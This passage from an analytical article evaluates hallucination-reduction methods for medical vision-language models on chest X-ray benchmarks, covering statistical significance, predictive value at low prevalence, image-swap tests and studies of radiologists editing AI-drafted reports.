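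### How much does fine-tuning contribute?

In RULE's own component tests, fine-tuning appears to be the main source of its gain. With ordinary retrieval, preference fine-tuning raised accuracy from 77.15% to 84.07% on IU-Xray and from 67.35% to 80.14% on MIMIC-CXR. Using the statistical test to choose how many reports to retrieve then added almost four percentage points on each dataset.

The format of the training data also affected accuracy. On IU-Xray, accuracy was 84.07% after training on yes-or-no questions like those in the test and 81.61% after training on image descriptions. A mixture of both gave 76.33%, less than a point above the unmodified model. Xia and colleagues conclude that training on questions teaches the model to balance its own knowledge against the reports. It could instead just teach the model to answer yes-or-no questions, a possibility the paper does not check by training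 without reports.

The MMed-RAG paper tests its components by adding them one at a time. The question score in this table is the average of accuracy, F1 and AUROC on IU-Xray, and the report score is the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR.

| Version | Question score | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 68.99 | 10.04 |
| With retrieval | 77.12 | 13.23 |
| With retrieval and selection of reports | 79.56 | 17.92 |
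| With retrieval, selection and fine-tuning | 85.80 | 29.80 |

Retrieval alone provided almost half of the gain on questions. It provided only 16% of the gain in the report score, while fine-tuning provided 60%. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because fine-tuning came last and was never tested without the reports.

*Focus on What Matters* (2025) suggests that training can raise BLEU substantially without retrieval. On IU-Xray, LLaVA-Med 1.5 scored 0.99 with DoLa and 1.13 with OPERA. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights, the scores rose to 8.93 and 9.23. These values may be on a different BLEU scale from the ones above, but within the paper, fine-tuning multiplied the score by eight or nine, while switching decoding methods changed it by at most 0.3 points. Much of the gain from fine-tuning could come from learning how radiologists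 in a collection phrase their reports.

The MMed-RAG abstract reports an average improvement of 43.8% in "factual accuracy", which is the mean of an 18.5% improvement on questions and a 69.1% improvement on reports, both relative to the unmodified model. The 69.1% is a gain in word overlap with the reference reports, not in factual accuracy. Relative gains also look larger than gains in points. On IU-Xray, accuracy rose by 14 points, from 75.47% to 89.54%, a relative gain of 18.6%. The 47.4% in RULE's abstract similarly combines questions and reports.

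### Differences too small to count

Even a perfectly accurate table would contain some luck, because a different sample of questions would give slightly different scores. For a method that is about 75% accurate on $n=2{,}573$ independent questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2573}}\approx 1.7\text{ points}$$

in either direction. At 90% accuracy it is about 1.2 points.

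The true margin is wider, because answers to questions about the same image are not independent. If those answers had a correlation of 0.2, the margin at 75% accuracy would grow to about 2.2 points. At the extreme, if a model got either all or none of each image's questions right, the effective sample size would be 589, the number of images, and the margin would be 3.5 points.

DoLa leads greedy decoding on IU-Xray by 1.1 points, or 29 questions. MCRAG leads MMed-RAG by 0.58 points, or about 15 questions. Because the methods answer the same questions, the right test counts only those that one method got right and the other wrong. A lead of 15 would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 59 such questions. That is possible but unlikely, since the two methods made roughly 254 and 269 errors, and MCRAG uses a different image encoder and ranks reports differently. Neither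 paper publishes the question-by-question comparison.

On MIMIC-CXR, MCRAG leads MMed-RAG by 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues report that MCRAG's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points over three runs, but those runs used the same questions, so this figure leaves out the luck of which questions the test contains. They also appear to have compared settings on the test itself, because the best setting in those comparisons scored 84.91%, the same as in the main results. Using 5 reports gave 84.10%, using 20 gave 84.60%, and removing a smaller share of the links in the medical graph gave 83.47%. Picking the best of several settings on the test questions makes a score slightly too high, and here the choice of setting changed accuracy by about as much as MCRAG's lead.

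Yang and colleagues' component tests also give reason for caution about the graph. Without the graph, MCRAG's accuracy was 81.26%, lower than greedy decoding's. With a graph that no one had reviewed by hand, accuracy was 80.34%. Yang and colleagues write that the unreviewed graph recovered part of the gain, but that version did worst in their own results. Any benefit from the graph therefore depends on people checking its links.

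### Which results hold up

RULE's result on IU-Xray is the most reliable. Its lead of almost ten points over DoLa is far beyond the margin of error, its figures are consistent with one another, and the improvement consists of fewer wrong "yes" answers. A version of LLaVA-Med trained to use retrieved reports answers these questions better than the same model without that training, whichever decoding method in the table is used. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the reports and how much from the training.

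The case is much weaker on MIMIC-CXR. If greedy decoding's accuracy there is 82.54%, RULE leads it by 1.4 points and MMed-RAG by 1.0. Leads that small could be due to chance, and they are a small improvement for the work of training a model and building a search system. MCRAG's lead of 2.4 points is larger, but it relies on a baseline copied from another team's experiment.

The order of the three trained methods is uncertain. MMed-RAG leads RULE by 1.7 points on IU-Xray but trails it by 0.35 on MIMIC-CXR. VCD's poor result on IU-Xray looks genuine for this model and set-up, since its row fits the full test and it trails greedy decoding by almost eight points. OPERA's IU-Xray row should not count as evidence until someone repeats the test.

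Xia and colleagues have released their questions and code, so another group could run OPERA on all 2,573 questions, confirm greedy decoding's score on MIMIC-CXR, and train LLaVA-Med on the same questions without any retrieved reports. Applying greedy decoding and DoLa to that trained model would then give the first fair comparison of decoding and retrieval.

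## What do accuracy scores leave out about reliability?

Even a fair comparison on IU-Xray would not show how far a doctor can trust a positive answer, because that depends on how common the finding is. RULE has the most reliable result in the standard comparison. Xia and colleagues report that it had a recall of 80.79% and a precision of 75.41%, so about three in four of its yes answers were correct. But the correct answer was yes for 26.7% of the questions, and many findings are far rarer than that among patients.

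RULE wrongly answered yes to 181 of the 1,886 questions whose answer was no. Its specificity, the share of absent findings that it correctly denies, is therefore 90.4%. If $r$ is recall, $c$ specificity and $\pi$ the share of patients with the finding, the share of positive answers that are true (the positive predictive value) is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

If 200 of 10,000 patients (2%) had the finding, RULE would detect about 162 of them and miss 38. It would also report the finding in about 940 of the 9,800 patients who didn't have it, so only 15% of its positive answers would be correct.

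| Patients with the finding | True positive answers, as a share of all positive answers | RULE's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 75% | 87.8% | 73.3% |
| 10% | 48% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 15% | 90.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 90.4% | 99.5% |

RULE's accuracy rises slightly as the finding becomes rarer, but its positive answers become mostly false. For half of them to be true at 2% prevalence, specificity would have to reach 98.4%. This calculation assumes that RULE's recall and specificity on the IU-Xray questions would stay the same for a single rare finding, which they may not, because those questions cover many findings.

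*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) measured the same effect in practice at a Chicago hospital system. The study used a report-writing model to look for unexpected pneumothoraxes that warranted a call to the patient's doctors. Only 33 of 97,651 radiographs showed one. The system flagged 78 radiographs, including 24 of the 33. Its specificity was 99.9%, yet fewer than a third of its flags were for the cases it was meant to find, and 22 of the flagged radiographs showed no pneumothorax at all. With RULE's specificity, it would have raised about 9,400 false alarms.

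### Misses and false alarms have different costs

Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. In the 2% example, RULE misses 38 cases and raises 940 false alarms in 10,000 patients. A hypothetical, more cautious model that detects 60% of cases and has a specificity of 99% would miss 80 cases and raise 98 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 98.2%, eight points higher than RULE's, even though it would miss more than twice as many cases.

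If one miss does as much harm as $w$ false alarms, RULE is the better choice when

$$38w+940<80w+98,$$

which is when $w$ exceeds about 20. A hospital might well set $w$ above 20 for a pneumothorax, which can kill within hours. For an old scar it would set $w$ much lower, because neither missing the scar nor calling it something else harmless affects treatment. Choosing between the models requires both error rates, separately for each finding.

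Few evaluations record how serious an error is. *RadMatch* puts each finding in one of four tiers (critical, urgent, notable or routine) and counts errors in the first three as significant. The tier depends on why the doctor ordered the scan, so leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the purpose was to rule one out. When radiologists marked 1,582 errors in CT reports, they considered only 29% significant, so a plain error count would have included mostly mistakes that don't change care. But when radiologists reviewed 100 errors that the software had classified as significant, they downgraded 25.

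### Does the answer change when the image does?

A model can also score well without using the X-ray, by guessing the answer from the question. Researchers test for this by keeping the question the same and changing the image.

*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on yes-or-no questions from three medical collections. Average accuracy was 76% with the right image, 54% with no image or a black one, and 56% with a random medical image. In each case, about 60% of the answers were the same as with the right image, which is not far above the half or so that would match if the answers were independent at these accuracy rates. More worrying, the models gave their chosen answer an average probability of 0.87 with the right image and 0.90 with a random one.

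The drop in accuracy after removing an image is hard to interpret because it depends on the model's default answer. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a test on CT and MRI scans, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when it had no image, so its accuracy was very high for normal cases and very low for abnormal ones. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that removing the images lowered the accuracy of two small Qwen3-VL models from 48.7% to 32.9% and from 53.9% to 36.5% on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25%. Two other models fell to 21.9%, below guessing, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.

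Replacing the X-ray with another patient's avoids this problem. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 questions from MIMIC-CXR. For questions about whether a finding was present, they swapped in one X-ray from a patient with the same label for that finding, so a correct answer should stay the same, and another from a patient with the opposite label, so it should change.

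For comparison, the table includes MedGemma-27B-text, which receives only the question, and RAD-DINO, an image classifier that receives only the X-ray. Balanced accuracy covers the questions that no one could answer without the image, and a system that always gives the same answer scores 50. RAD-DINO's accuracy figures come from fewer questions than the other systems' figures.

| System | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
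|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Three of the five VLMs clearly used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the X-ray showed the opposite. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering yes every time scores 100%, and the system that received no image scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B.

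The wording of the prompt can determine whether LLaVA-Med, the usual baseline in comparisons of remedies, works at all. In the standard comparison, it correctly answered no to about three-quarters of the IU-Xray questions whose answer was no, so it doesn't ignore the image under every prompt. When Lotfinia and colleagues used a terser prompt, it returned mostly empty outputs.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers of the three VLMs that used the image. Blacking out a region of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest, changed 10% to 15%. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the finding, because some of the evidence may lie outside the marked region. Two radiologists who took the same test changed 38% and 13% of their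 correct answers.

These tests can expose a model that doesn't use the X-ray, which no accuracy score can do, but they can't show that a model relies on the right features of the image. For example, a model that detected chest tubes instead of trapped air could pass the swap test for pneumothorax. The tests also used short answers, so they don't measure how much each sentence of a report depends on the image.

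A model can answer consistently without relying on the image, so measuring consistency is not a good substitute for testing whether the model uses the image. In *PSF-Med* (2026), MedGemma-27B rarely changed its answer when the question was reworded, but it also gave the same answer 84% to 89% of the time when a blank white image replaced the real one.

Wu and colleagues used the image test to predict which answers were wrong. They measured how the probability of an answer changed when the image was missing, black, noisy or blurred, and trained a small classifier on those changes. VCD makes a similar comparison, but uses it to change the answer. The classifier ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 74% of the time, against 56% to 58% for methods that mainly check whether repeated answers agree. The models could have kept their error rate to at most 5% by answering only the 32% of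 questions with the lowest predicted risk. A hospital would need its own set of questions with known answers to train such a classifier.

### Training and testing at the same hospital

Many radiology models have learned from the hospital that supplies the test. Kolli and colleagues note that CheXagent trained on MIMIC-CXR's official training set. With greedy decoding it led MedGemma by almost 15 points on their questions from MIMIC-CXR but trailed it by seven on VQA-RAD. The official training set excludes the test reports, so CheXagent need not have memorized any answers. But it has seen X-rays from the same scanners and reports in the same style. (VQA-RAD's CT and MRI scans probably explain part of the reversal for a chest X-ray model.)

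Researchers at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic found a similar gap for MAIRA-2. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, MAIRA-X, trained on 3.1 million Mayo studies. On held-out Mayo studies, MAIRA-X beat MAIRA-2 by ten points or more on ROUGE-L and on two clinical scores. The researchers conclude that MAIRA-2 does not generalize well to Mayo's data, although it had trained on public collections from several institutions. That test favored MAIRA-X, which had trained on other Mayo studies. The researchers also trained MAIRA-X further on MIMIC-CXR before comparing the two models on that collection, so neither result shows how MAIRA-X would perform at a hospital whose data it had not trained on.

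Scores from different hospitals are not comparable. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model fine-tuned on two American collections and then on X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals. Its RadGraph F1 was 25.8 on MIMIC-CXR and 58.6 on the Chinese test set. More uniform wording in the Chinese reports could account for much of that difference. In a sample from the Chinese test set, at least three expert evaluators preferred the model's report to the published one in only 15.3% of cases.

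External tests can reveal that a model depends on one hospital's habits, but a good result at a second hospital doesn't guarantee one at a third. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their swaps on CheXpert, and every system behaved as it had on MIMIC-CXR. This makes their finding about image use more general, but it provides little evidence of accuracy in, for example, a rural clinic with portable equipment.

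### How well do current models read chest X-rays?

*RadMatch* compared ten report-writing models with a fixed report that describes a normal chest and ignores the image, using the test sets of ReXrank, a public leaderboard. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors on average, compared with 2.08 for the best model, CheXagent-2, and 2.28 for MAIRA-2. Only three of the ten models did significantly better than the fixed report. On IU-Xray, where most patients are healthy, the best model had 0.37 significant errors and the fixed report had 0.38. Across three datasets, models beat the fixed report in 6 of 30 comparisons.

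A normal template report is a demanding but sensible baseline, because radiologists often start from one and edit it. A model improves on the template only if it adds more correct significant findings than false ones. The best models conveyed about half of the significant findings on MIMIC-CXR and 60% on IU-Xray.

Radiologists still do better on direct questions. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, Lotfinia and colleagues measured 86% and 82% accuracy for two radiologists and 50% to 73% for the eight systems. The systems that used the image reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the cases without it. Such false positives make positive answers unreliable when a finding is rare. On another 80 cases, all with the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes, higher than any of the three radiologists.

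Rankings of newer systems also depend on the metric. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's own evaluation, compares two versions of a radiology model on the ReXGradient collection. The newer version scored higher on the metric the developer considers closest to clinical correctness (73.0% against 68.9%) but lower on BLEU (0.039 against 0.042). It also scored more than six points lower on a simpler version of the same clinical metric.

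General-purpose models hosted by AI companies have not closed the gap in the available tests. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got at most 36% of cases right from the image alone, though both have successors that may do better.

### Have the remedies been tried on these models?

Most tests of VCD, DoLa, OPERA and retrieval use models from 2023 and 2024 with about seven billion parameters. The exceptions are also small, such as MedGemma (four billion parameters) and CheXagent (three billion), which Kolli and colleagues tested. None of the studies covered here applies these methods to a leading hosted model.

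One reason is that the decoding methods need a model's logits, earlier layers or attention weights, but companies that host models often return only the finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Those probabilities are not enough to run DoLa or OPERA, but they would be enough to try VCD on yes-or-no questions, by sending each question once with the real image and once with a noisy copy. Retrieval works with any model that accepts enough text. The large open models in the swap test, such as Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, would allow all of these methods.

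Giving a model its full input may also help more than applying a method to reduce hallucination. MAIRA-2 reached a fourteen-label F1 of 16.02 on MIMIC-CXR when it used Clinical Contrastive Decoding but received only a single image. Sharma and colleagues list a published score of 42.7 for the same model on a similar measure, and the missing inputs probably explain much of the difference.

### Do AI drafts help radiologists?

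In practice a radiologist checks the draft, so the final report is what matters. In the largest live test so far, in Chicago, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier. Average time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. In a blinded review of 800 reports, other radiologists found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

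These results are good evidence that drafts save time without an obvious loss of quality, which no benchmark could have shown. They are weaker evidence about rare, serious errors, because there were only 33 corrections and the data are also consistent with a correction rate that had roughly halved or doubled. The radiologists also chose when to use the drafts, and the hospital didn't assign patients at random. The model was trained on the hospital's own reports, so results could differ at another hospital.

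Bai and colleagues ran a prospective study with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Junior radiologists who started from AI drafts took 121 seconds instead of 148, and experts gave their reports a higher average quality score (4.36 against 4.12). At least three experts preferred the unedited AI draft to the junior radiologist's report in only 30.4% of cases.

Other studies report larger time savings under less realistic conditions. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 758 public X-rays with and without drafts. With drafts, their average time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity also improved for several findings, including a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), where it rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic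 Radiology* notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports that median reporting time in a Singapore study fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays, when radiologists used an AI tool. The tool builds reports from a disease classifier's findings, which radiologists accept or reject. The same radiologists had read the same 1,054 X-rays without the tool at least four weeks earlier, so some of the speed could come from familiarity. The study did not assess accuracy, so it can't show whether a 12-second reading was efficient or careless.

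Radiologists can also grade unedited drafts against the image. Sharma and colleagues had nine radiologists review original and MAIRA-X reports for 600 studies without knowing which was which.

| | Original reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| With a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| With a missing finding | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| With a wrong statement | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Needing no changes | 84.5% | 79.4% |

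The difference in critical error rates is statistically significant and amounts to 16 more reports with a critical error per thousand, although the paper calls the rates comparable. Most of MAIRA-X's disadvantage came from omissions. The gap was small for wrong statements, the category that includes hallucinated findings. The comparison also gives an error rate for radiologists. Benchmarks that treat the radiologist's report as the answer key set that rate to zero by definition. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of another system with a similar pattern. Readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and identified false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively.

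### Which errors stay in the final report?

An AI draft's score does not show how many errors remain after a radiologist edits it. Suppose 4.6% of drafts contain a critical error and radiologists fail to correct a third of these errors. About 1.5% of final reports would still contain one, not counting any errors the radiologists add. If they failed to correct two-thirds, 3.1% would, about the same as for reports written without AI. The benefit of a draft depends heavily on how often radiologists catch its errors.

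Experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest that radiologists often fail to catch an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In another mammography study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers followed wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first and in 34% when they had already made their own judgment. Explanations of the AI's output cut both rates by about half.

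Both studies used single ratings with planted errors, so the rates don't transfer directly to chest X-ray reports. A fluent draft could be more persuasive than a rating, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Readers may also become less careful over time. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) notes that radiologists in a study of 756 chest X-rays accepted more AI reports as the trial went on. They may have learned that the drafts were good or begun checking them less closely.

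In the Singapore study, radiologists removed at least one of the tool's findings in 46.7% of cases but added a finding it had missed in only 3.1%. They clearly rejected false findings, but the low rate of additions could mean either that the tool rarely missed anything or that radiologists stopped searching once they had reviewed its findings. In the second case, some omissions may have survived review. If omissions are harder for readers to notice than false findings, a method that reduces hallucinated findings but causes more omissions would be a poor tradeoff.

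Researchers who plant errors in draft reports know where each one is, so they can count how many remain in the final report. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study with three readers, used GPT-4 to add one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, to half of its simulated chest CT drafts. A larger study with chest X-rays could use drafts from the same model with and without visual contrastive decoding (VCD) or retrieval, and measure which set leads to fewer serious errors in the signed reports.
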